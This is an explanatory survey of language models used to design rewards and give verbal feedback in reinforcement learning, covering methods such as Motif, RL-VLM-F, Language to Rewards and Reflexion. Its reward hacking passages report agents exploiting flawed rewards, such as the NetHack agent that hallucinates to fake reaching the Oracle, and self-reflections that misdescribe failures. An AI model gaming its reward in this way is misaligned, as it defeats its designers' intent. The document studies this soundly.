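# Language Models as Reward Designers and Verbal Teachers in Reinforcement Learning

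## Rewards, feedback and the problem of designing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Someone has to write the rule that determines the reward. This work is slow, experts often get it wrong, and it was difficult long before language models existed. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to help in two ways. A language model can write the rule or assign the rewards itself, and another agent learns from those rewards. It can also give feedback in words, such as a critique of a failed attempt, which the agent (often a language model itself) can learn from.

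### States, actions, rewards and returns

A wheeled robot moves along a corridor of five cells, with a charging dock in the rightmost cell. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, which here is the cell it stands in. Its *actions* are moving left and moving right. A *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. After each action, the environment supplies a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. One complete attempt is a *trajectory* or *rollout*.

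What the learning algorithm tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the whole trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1, in which case the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The states, actions, transition rules, discount factor and reward together form a Markov decision process.

The simplest reward for the robot is 10 points for reaching the dock and nothing otherwise. This is a *sparse* reward. It expresses only what the designer wants, and it works well in a corridor of five cells, where a robot moving at random will soon reach the dock. In a warehouse of ten thousand cells, random movement may almost never earn the 10 points, and a learner that has received only zeros cannot tell which moves are better. A *shaped* reward adds intermediate rewards, for instance 1 point for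 every move towards the dock. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer intended and others that are well aligned but too hard to learn from.

### Paying for progress

The shaped reward just described can give the robot a higher return for moving back and forth than for driving straight to the dock. Suppose the robot starts four cells from the dock and has 200 moves, with γ = 1. If it drives straight there, it earns 4 points for progress and 10 for arriving, 14 in all. If it instead alternates between moving one cell towards the dock and one cell away until time runs out, it earns 100 points, because it makes 100 moves towards the dock and loses nothing for moving away. The robot gets the highest return by delaying docking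 until the last possible moment.

Brad Knox, a reward-design researcher, uses nearly the same case in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 otherwise, its task is to maximise the number of steps it takes towards the goal, rather than to reach it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a target. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the target and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

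Charging for retreats as well as paying for advances is the obvious repair, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out its general form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the ordinary reward a bonus for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the robot, let Φ be minus the distance to the dock, so that the five cells have potentials −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. With γ = 1, a move right from the starting cell earns a bonus of (−3) − (−4) = +1, and the move back earns (−4) − (−3) = −1, so the round trip earns a total bonus of 0. Every route from the starting cell to the dock earns a total bonus of 0 − (−4) = 4, regardless of its length.

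The same cancellation works in general. When the discounted bonuses are summed over a trajectory of T steps, every intermediate potential cancels, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With γ below 1, the total for a single loop need not be exactly zero, but over a long enough run the first term approaches zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. If an episode ends, the remaining γᵀΦ(s_T) term might favour one final state over another. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the standard convention of setting the potential to zero in every terminal state.

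Ng and his co-authors proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the full argument, which is short. If Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a in state s, then subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that Q satisfies and rearranging gives the corresponding equation for the shaped problem. The shaped values are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since the same amount is subtracted from the value of every action in a given state, the best action stays the best. The theorem also has a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a bad policy optimal.

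The theorem does not establish whether a potential speeds up learning. That depends on choosing a good potential, and the ideal one is the best return achievable from each state, which the designer can know only by solving the problem. The guarantee also covers only bonuses added to a task reward that stays in place. Bahrpeyma classes reward programs generated by language models as replacements for the task reward unless the designer explicitly adds them to it, and preserving the original optimum is not defined for a replacement. Anyone who trains on such a program has to test whether it produces the intended behaviour.

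Human designers have mostly worked without the guarantee too. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving and reported that 13 of them shaped the reward. None of the eight shaping papers they examined in full detail used a recognised safe method. The reviewers also checked nine of the published reward functions and found that seven gave a higher return to a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination than to one in which the car never leaves its parking place.

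### The reward design problem

Singh and colleagues gave the designer's task a formal statement in 2010, and Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adapted it for their method of searching for reward code with a language model. The ingredients are a world model M (the states, actions and transition rules), a space of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm A_M that turns a reward function R into a trained policy, and a *fitness function* F that gives any finished policy a score for real success. (This F has nothing to do with the shaping bonus above; the literature happens to use the letter for both.) In Eureka's version every component is code and the task comes as a sentence of text. The problem is then to write reward code R such that

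F(A_M(R))

is as high as possible. For the corridor robot, F might be the share of test runs in which it reaches the dock.

Under this definition, a reward is good if a particular learner trained on it ends up with a good policy. The reward need not resemble the fitness function F. The designer can test a reward against F only by training a policy on it and scoring that policy, so each guess requires a full training run. In practice, people propose a reward, train a policy, look at its behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. This is usually called *iterative reward design*, though *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also records the joke name "graduate student descent".

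*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how people design reward functions by hand. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent one. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% call their own rewards sub-optimal. Respondents were asked a slightly different question, whether the trained agent had behaved sub-optimally, and only four answered no.

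The same paper's experiments, which are more informative than its survey, used a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Success is the number of time steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth's group trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and repeated the ranking, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

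Changing the learning algorithm had equally drastic effects. One reward function gave a cumulative success score of 232,055 with DDQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and 107 with A2C, which adjusts the policy directly. Thirty more runs of each narrowed the gap but did not close it. Booth and colleagues use the term *reward overfitting* for cases where a reward function does better than some alternative with the learner on which the designer tested it, but worse than that alternative across learners in general. A claim that one reward function is better than another therefore needs to include the learning algorithm and its settings.

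They also gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour each to train the best agent they could. Fifty-three per cent submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had overfitted, meaning they had abandoned a reward that did markedly better with some standard algorithm than the one they submitted. Seven of the 30 were advanced undergraduates, so not everyone in the group was clearly an expert, and the study used a single toy domain, Hungry Thirsty. But mistakes should be easier to avoid in such a simple domain than in real robot tasks, which offer many more ways to go wrong.

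The most common error was to treat the reward as a grade for each situation on its own. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. As with the corridor robot, the rewards add up, so the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective, which nobody can write down completely, from the proxy reward used in training. Hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the policy towards behaviour that scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. They connect it with Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good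 measure. The proxy and the true objective tend to rise together early in training, but diverge under strong optimisation.

The circling cyclist had learned very well from the reward it was given. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm would not fix it and may well find the loophole sooner. In the survey by Booth's group, seven of the 24 practitioners had changed a reward because they saw an agent exploiting a loophole in it. The fitness function F can also be only a proxy for what the designer cares about, in which case a policy can rank highest on F and still do something the designer did not intend.

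### Learning from scores and from comparisons

Much of the later work involves training language models themselves, and the same reinforcement learning terms apply. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout is a complete answer. Researchers can change such a model's behavior by training it, which updates its weights, or by *prompting* it, which changes only the text it receives. When examples or comments on earlier attempts in that text improve the model's performance, researchers call this *in-context learning*. The improvement lasts only while that text remains in the model's input.

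The other way is to change the weights, usually by a *policy gradient*. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The algorithm samples some actions, measures their outcomes, and adjusts the weights to make each action more probable if its outcome was better than a baseline and less probable if it was worse. The update follows the average of A · ∇log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and the *advantage* A is the outcome minus the baseline.

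Methods differ in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes it from the model's own attempts: the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the group. A common version, which *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses, also divides by the group's standard deviation:

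Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If one of four attempts succeeds, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Before the division, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. Training makes the model more likely to produce the successful answer and less likely to produce the others.

If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all four succeed. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents this as a kind of natural curriculum, since learning concentrates on questions at the edge of the model's ability. That is reasonable for questions the model has mastered, but it also means the model learns nothing from those it cannot yet solve, however much computing goes into the attempts. *Train Less, Learn More*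 (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions on which every attempt failed and relative test performance, though a correlation across training checkpoints does not by itself show which causes which.

Sometimes there is no score at all, only a judgement that one attempt is better than another. The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which takes the probability that a judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B to depend on the difference between their returns:

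P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

When two options have equal returns, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The option with the higher return has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, collecting many comparisons and fitting the reward function that best accounts for them. Developers train the reward model this way in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Wang and colleagues describe. The resulting model is still a proxy, so it is open to reward hacking like any other.

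### Feedback in words

A score of zero shows that an attempt failed but not why. *Verbal feedback*, such as a critique, a correction or an error message, can explain the failure. If four programs all fail their tests, GRPO treats them the same, even though one may have crashed on an empty list and another may have returned the right answer in the wrong format. The error messages would show these differences.

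Learning from such feedback is called *verbal reinforcement learning*. Shinn and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 for Reflexion, an agent that writes reflections on its failures and rereads them before trying again, with its weights unchanged. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (September 2026), uses the term more broadly for any method in which an agent improves by using natural-language feedback from itself, a person, a tool or another model.

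The survey sorts the field by when language takes effect. Language as a *grounding signal* acts before any policy runs, by defining the task's goal, states, actions and reward. Eureka's reward code belongs here, although it also overlaps with training, according to the survey. Language as *deliberative feedback* acts while the agent is working, through criticism, debate or memory, without changing the weights, as in Reflexion. Language as a *learning signal* changes the weights, and so affects everything the model does afterwards.

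The survey illustrates all of this with a single coding agent fixing a bug. A written bug report sets the goal, and the project's test suite serves as an implicit reward. The agent drafts a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Later, its developers gather the successful and failed attempts and fine-tune the model on them. The experience carries over to other bugs only after this fine-tuning, through the updated weights.

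The broad sense includes ordinary preference training, where a judgement between two answers is reduced to a single number before it reaches the model, leaving little that is verbal. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge this, and arrange the training methods on a scale from those that keep the whole critique to those that keep only a number. They also acknowledge that the field has no counterpart to the theorem on potentials, since nobody has yet established under what conditions feedback in words makes an agent learn faster or learn a better policy.

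## First uses: models that score behaviour or fill in reward templates (2022–2024)

Before language models wrote whole reward functions, researchers used them to produce rewards in two simpler ways. Some had the model judge an agent's behaviour and used the judgement as the reward. Others wrote the pieces of a reward function by hand and had the model choose which pieces to use and set their numerical values. The models in these experiments, from GPT-3 to early versions of Gemini and GPT-4, are long out of date, so the error rates below don't describe current models.

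### A yes or no for each episode

Some behaviour, such as "versatile" negotiating, is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a prompt with four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (a few examples or a definition), a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether the agent's behaviour met the objective. A small program then looked for "yes" or "no" in the answer and turned it into a reward of 1 or 0. The agent updated its policy and played another episode, which GPT-3 scored in the same way, while GPT-3's weights stayed fixed.

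The group tested this on three kinds of game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The agent had to learn one user's standards, such as rejecting any offer below 30%. In the matrix games, two players each choose between two actions, and GPT-3 had to identify the outcomes that satisfied a named concept, such as equality, without any examples. In DealOrNoDeal, an agent called Alice bargains over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps. Alice had to learn a bargaining style, such as stubborn or competitive, from three annotated negotiations.

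For each game, the researchers also wrote a true reward function, which they kept out of the prompt and used to check the results. As a baseline, they used a small supervised model trained on the same examples or, in the matrix games, GPT-3 with no stated objective.

| Game | GPT-3's labels correct | Agent correct, GPT-3 reward | Agent correct, comparison method | Agent correct, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
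| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 90% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents did better than GPT-3, their judge, because an agent needs to find only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to identify all of them. GPT-3 also made more mistakes when the researchers shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, and they suspect that its training data contained the standard versions of these games. With a single Ultimatum Game example, leaving out the explanation lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy by about 32% on average.

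Ten people then chose a negotiating style and labelled three examples of it. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the resulting agents 3.72 for matching their style, against 1.56 for agents trained on the reversed labels. Agents trained to do the opposite are easy to outscore, so the ratings show that the labels had an effect but not that the agents negotiated well.

The yes-or-no reward is also sparse, since even a negotiation of 100 steps earns only one verdict.

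### Preferences between game messages

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) worked on a much longer task, the dungeon game NetHack, where an agent may survive for thousands of turns. NetHack prints a short message on 10 to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from games played by an existing agent, formed 500,000 pairs, and had the language model Llama 2 70B choose the better message in each pair, or neither. They fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, then trained a new agent on the reward model's output without using Llama again.

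An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained to maximise the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to Llama's preference for events that tend to lead to further progress, such as opening a door or finding a hidden passage. The learned reward therefore resembles an estimate of future return, which would make a good shaping potential. But Motif adds the reward directly, not as a difference between potentials, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the original task's optimal policy stays the same.

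The reward was also easy to steer with a sentence in the prompt. One favouring combat led to 150% more kills, one favouring gold led to 106% more gold, and one favouring descent led to only 17% more descents. The combat version also rewarded attacks on the agent's own pet.

Llama's judgements had visible faults, including a tendency to prefer longer messages. In one published answer, Llama favoured "There is a staircase up here" because stairs might lead deeper into the dungeon, although a staircase up leads the other way. It also favoured handling armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack but impossible with the actions this agent had. The researchers divided each message's reward by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, to keep the agent from endlessly pursuing the messages Llama favoured.

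The strangest result came from a task that rewards the agent for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward added to the task reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, whereas earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. Yet it almost never left the first level. It killed a yellow mold, ate the corpse, began to hallucinate, and stayed near another monster until the hallucination made that monster look like the Oracle, which was enough to pass the environment's check for success.

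The loophole was in that check, not in Llama's preferences, but an agent trained on the task reward alone never found it. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can produce reward hacking when combined. Rewording the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. A reader comparing the two prompts would have had little reason to expect such different behaviour.

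### Judging from images

Most robot tasks do not come with text messages, but a simulator can always produce a picture. CLIP, a vision-language model released by OpenAI in 2021, converts images and sentences into vectors, and its training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together. In 2022 the MineDojo project adapted CLIP to Minecraft with a large collection of gameplay videos and used it to reward agents. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP without any such adaptation. If t is the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and x(s) is the vector for the image of state s, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

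R(s) = t · x(s) / (|t| |x(s)|)

The group trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses. It succeeded in every test episode on five of them: kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips successfully in 64% of episodes, but never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. One of the authors rated the videos, counting an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

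A robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is simply standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP could not tell them apart. Standing on one leg may have been impossible because the simulated robot has round feet.

Changing the simulator's graphics also raised the success rate for kneeling, from 36% with the original appearance to 91% with more realistic textures, and to 100% after the researchers also moved the camera. These results required the largest available CLIP model; with three smaller ones, the robot never learned to kneel. CLIP's rewards matched human labels steadily better as model size increased, but success jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. A designer could not have predicted where that jump would come from the match with human labels alone.

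*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced similarity scores with comparisons, much as Motif had done for text. It gives a vision-language model a one-sentence goal and two images from the agent's attempts. The model first describes the images and how they differ with respect to the goal. In response to a second prompt, it then picks the image closer to the goal, and the method discards the pair if the model finds no difference. The method trains a reward model on the remaining answers and keeps updating it as the agent improves and produces new images.

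On seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope, RL-VLM-F did better than rewards based on CLIP similarity or on scores between 0 and 1 from the same vision-language model. In the drawer task, the reward learned from direct scores stayed at zero, probably because the model had given almost every image a 0. In six of the seven tasks, RL-VLM-F also matched or beat training on comparisons that always agreed with the benchmark's hand-written reward. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the hand-written reward includes an unnecessary bonus for grasping the cube.

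The judge made most of its errors on pairs of images that showed similar progress, and the learned reward fluctuated even during a successful run. Gemini-Pro did poorly on the cloth task, so the researchers switched to GPT-4V, where a quota limited them to 500 comparisons. They also made the robot invisible in the images for three tasks and started its gripper near the object. The policies received exact positions from the simulator, so the claim that the method needs only images and a sentence applies only to the reward. A later method, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), omits the reward model and trains the policy directly on such comparisons.

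### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used the language model before the robot moved instead of asking it to judge the result. People usually describe what a robot should achieve, such as standing up, and not the force each motor should apply. Yu's group at Google DeepMind therefore had GPT-4 translate instructions into rewards and left the movements to an optimiser. The reward is a sum of hand-written penalty terms:

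R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far a quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, is from its target. The parameter ψᵢ sets the target, nᵢ turns this error into a penalty that is smallest when the error is zero, and wᵢ sets the penalty's weight.

Take the instruction "Turn on the faucet", given to a simulated arm with a many-jointed hand. In the first stage, GPT-4 fills in a template for describing motion. The template has slots for the object the palm should approach, the objects that should end up close together, and whether a drawer or faucet should be open or closed. Here the palm should approach the faucet handle and the faucet should be open. In the second stage, GPT-4 turns the description into calls to functions that the researchers had written. The essential lines of one result are:

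```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "faucet_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("faucet", 1)
```

Let d be the distance in metres from palm to handle, and let q run from 0 for a closed faucet to 1 for an open one. With squared errors and the default weights, these two lines give

R = −5d² − 10(q − 1)²

With the hand 0.4 metres away and the faucet closed, the reward is −0.8 − 10 = −10.8. Bringing the hand to the handle raises it to −10, and opening the faucet then raises it to 0. When the researchers removed the first stage, one sampled program contained only the faucet term, so moving the hand closer would not have raised the reward. They report that the same omission was common when GPT-4 wrote drawer-opening rewards without the first stage.

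Language to Rewards controls the robot with a motion optimiser, MuJoCo MPC, instead of training a policy. The optimiser uses a simulator to plan a short sequence of actions with a high reward, sends the current action to the robot, and plans again from the new state. Users can watch the movement as it develops and correct it in words. It took four instructions to get a four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs and moonwalk, the last of which described a moonwalk.

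The group tested the system on 17 tasks, nine on the four-legged robot and eight on the arm, generating ten reward programs for each task and running each program 50 times. The system reliably completed 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code-as-Policies, an earlier method in which a language model combines ready-made skills such as closing the hand. Yu and colleagues also demonstrated pushing and grasping on a real arm, after adding a hand-written term to discourage fast, jerky movements.

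### From templates to free-form code

The methods differ most in how often they call a model and in what people must prepare beforehand.

| Method | Calls to the model | What a person can inspect | Human preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge | One per episode, or a saved batch | The prompt and each answer | Examples or a definition; programs to convert episodes to text |
| Motif | About 500,000 comparisons, before training | The choices, but not the network fitted to them | A source of text messages; rules for repeated and low rewards |
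| CLIP similarity | One image per step, 10 million steps for the humanoid | The sentence and the scores | Realistic textures and a suitable camera angle |
| RL-VLM-F | Up to 500–20,000 comparisons, depending on the task | The comparisons, but not the network fitted to them | A goal sentence; edited images in some tasks |
| Language to Rewards | Two per instruction | Every term, target and weight | Templates and reward terms for each type of robot |

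Language to Rewards takes the least computation to run and is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the two lines for the faucet and see what the robot will be rewarded for. Judges can handle a wider range of goals, including styles of negotiation that nobody has defined, but it is much harder to find out why they gave a particular score. The image judge RL-VLM-F, as tested, compared single images, which cannot show how fast something is moving.

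The template is narrow because its list of terms is fixed. If no term measures what a task needs, GPT-4 cannot add one, and the system as built could not express a reward that changes over time. A new type of robot needs a new template. Yu and colleagues accepted these limits because they made the output more stable, and they named reliable design of reward functions from scratch as an important next step. Free-form code would still be readable and take little compute to run, and it would let the model invent its own terms. But the code would still need access to the quantities it refers to, and for some tasks these are awkward to define. Wang, Sun and colleagues give the example of folding cloth, where a program would have to track many points on the fabric, and the points that matter can change from one fold to the next.

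## Reflexion: an agent that learns from its own written criticism (2023)

Motif, RL-VLM-F and Language to Rewards turn language into numbers for an agent or an optimiser to use. In Reflexion, the agent for which the term "verbal reinforcement learning" was coined, a language model does the reverse, turning a bare success or failure into words. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) proposed this as a less demanding alternative to updating the model's weights by reinforcement learning, which needs many training samples and a lot of computing when the model is large.

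### How the loop works

Reflexion has three components. The *actor* is a language model that attempts the task. The *evaluator*, which can be another language model or a few lines of ordinary code, scores the attempt. The *self-reflection model* reads the attempt and its score and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently. A memory holds these notes. A run goes as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory τₜ of actions and observations.
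2. The evaluator gives the trajectory a score, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ), which is usually just success or failure.
3. If the attempt succeeded, or the agent has used up its trials, the run ends.
4. Otherwise, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the notes already in memory, and writes a new reflection.
5. The program adds the reflection to the memory, resets the environment and returns to step 1, with the memory now part of the actor's prompt.

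The memory usually holds one to three reflections, because the models of 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once. When it is full, each new reflection replaces the oldest one. The actor can also read the current trajectory as it works, but only the reflections are kept after a reset.

Any agent that learns from rewards has to work out which of its many actions caused a bad outcome, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem. The self-reflection model can identify a particular action, describe its consequences and suggest a better one. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on how well the model can evaluate itself, and that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

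### The mug and the desk lamp

One example in the Reflexion paper comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a room with two desks, six drawers, six shelves and other furniture. On its first attempt, it searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the simulator lists both a mug and a desk lamp. It picks up the mug but overlooks the lamp and goes to desk 2 to look for one. Desk 2 has no lamp, but the agent writes that it has found one and tries twice to use it. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

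In its reflection, the agent writes that it failed because it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there next time. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The first attempt failed because the agent missed the lamp on desk 1 and then tried to use it from desk 2. Shinn and colleagues present this example as a correction of inefficient planning, but the order was not the problem, since the successful attempt also takes the mug first. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, which would not help in a different room. The researchers also suggest that people could monitor reflections to check an agent's intentions before it uses a tool. This example is a reason for caution, because the written explanation does not match what went wrong.

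### Self-Refine, and what memory adds

In the same month, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described a simpler loop in which a single model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. The model gets a different prompt for each of the three steps. If x is the task, y₀ the first draft and fb₀ the feedback on it, the next draft is

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

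where M is the model and p_refine is the prompt for rewriting. The loop stops after at most four rounds, or earlier if the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough. In one example, the model writes a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better, and the next version uses the formula.

Self-Refine's prompts ask for feedback that identifies a specific fault and proposes a concrete change. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On mathematics problems, however, Self-Refine raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Models often failed to notice their mistakes, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gains exceeded five percentage points when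 an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong. Researchers went on to study whether models can correct themselves without such help.

Self-Refine also keeps earlier drafts and comments in the prompt, but only while it is revising a single output. This suits a paragraph or a function, which the model can edit, but an agent that has opened six drawers and walked to the wrong desk cannot edit its past actions. It has to start again, and Reflexion gives it a stored reflection on the failed attempt, without which it would know no more than it did the first time. In the published examples, the agent always retries the same task, but later systems have memories that carry over to new tasks.

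### Household tasks

Shinn's group tested Reflexion on 134 ALFWorld tasks of six types, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. The actor was GPT-3 with ReAct, an earlier prompting method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The simulator reports only whether the task is complete, so the agent also needs a way to tell when it is stuck. One version used a hand-written rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. Another asked a language model to judge whether the agent was stuck. The baseline agent restarted tasks in the same way but wrote no reflections.

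With the hand-written rule, the Reflexion agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. The baseline stopped improving after six or seven trials, and the researchers report a 22-percentage-point advantage for Reflexion. The baseline failed many times because it acted as if it held an object it had never picked up. Reflection removed almost all of these failures and also helped the agent search a room more thoroughly over several attempts.

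The baseline could retry too, so this is fairly good evidence that the reflections helped. But the total of 130 includes tasks the agent solved only on retries, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would succeed on its first attempt at a new task.

### Questions graded against the right answer

Reflexion used 100 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one version, the agent received the relevant passages, and GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. In another, it had to search Wikipedia itself, and GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. The largest gain, from 30% to 55%, came from an older model, text-davinci-003, in the search version.

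After each attempt, the environment checked the agent's answer against the answer key and signaled a failure if the two did not match exactly. The agent then reflected and tried again, until it succeeded or had failed three times in a row. It never saw the correct answer, but it learned when its own was wrong. A user with a real question usually could not give it that information. Because a correct answer ended the run, the agent could never replace it with a wrong one.

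For some questions, this signal almost reveals the answer. In one example from Shinn and colleagues, the agent has to say which musician has been in more bands, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty. It first credits Craig with six bands and Doherty with seven, answers Doherty, and learns that this is incorrect. On the second attempt, it credits both with seven but still answers Craig, and is marked correct.

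The reflections could also be wrong. For another question, the agent must name the role in the television comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* for which an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* is best known. The agent first looks up Gorden Kaye, who was not in the film, and answers incorrectly. It then looks up Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and answers correctly. But the reflection printed with the example recommends looking up Gorden Kaye.

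Still, telling the agent that its answer was wrong and letting it try again does not explain the whole gain. The baselines could also retry, with some randomness in their output, but they solved none of the questions they had initially failed. This is a weak control, because the baseline setting in the code that Shinn and colleagues released gives the agent no information about its last attempt. A better control let the agent read its full previous attempt. When the passages were supplied, adding a reflection to that control raised accuracy by a further eight percentage points on 100 questions.

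### Programs checked by the model's own tests

For each programming problem, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own, ran its program on them, and submitted the program if it passed them all. If not, it reflected on the failures and rewrote the program, keeping one reflection in memory. Reflexion used the benchmark's hidden tests only to judge the submitted program.

The main benchmarks were HumanEval and MBPP, in which the model writes short Python functions. The group also translated some of the problems into Rust, which has a stricter compiler, and collected 40 difficult problems from the programming site LeetCode. The table shows the share of problems solved and two measures of how often the model's own tests were misleading.

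| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion | Programs wrong despite passing the model's tests | Programs right despite failing the model's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | – | – |

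The fourth column is a share of the programs that passed all the model's tests, and the fifth is a share of those that failed at least one.

On MBPP in Python, Reflexion did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to wrong programs that pass the model's own tests, which the agent submits without trying to fix. Of the programs that passed these tests, only 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP (fourth column).

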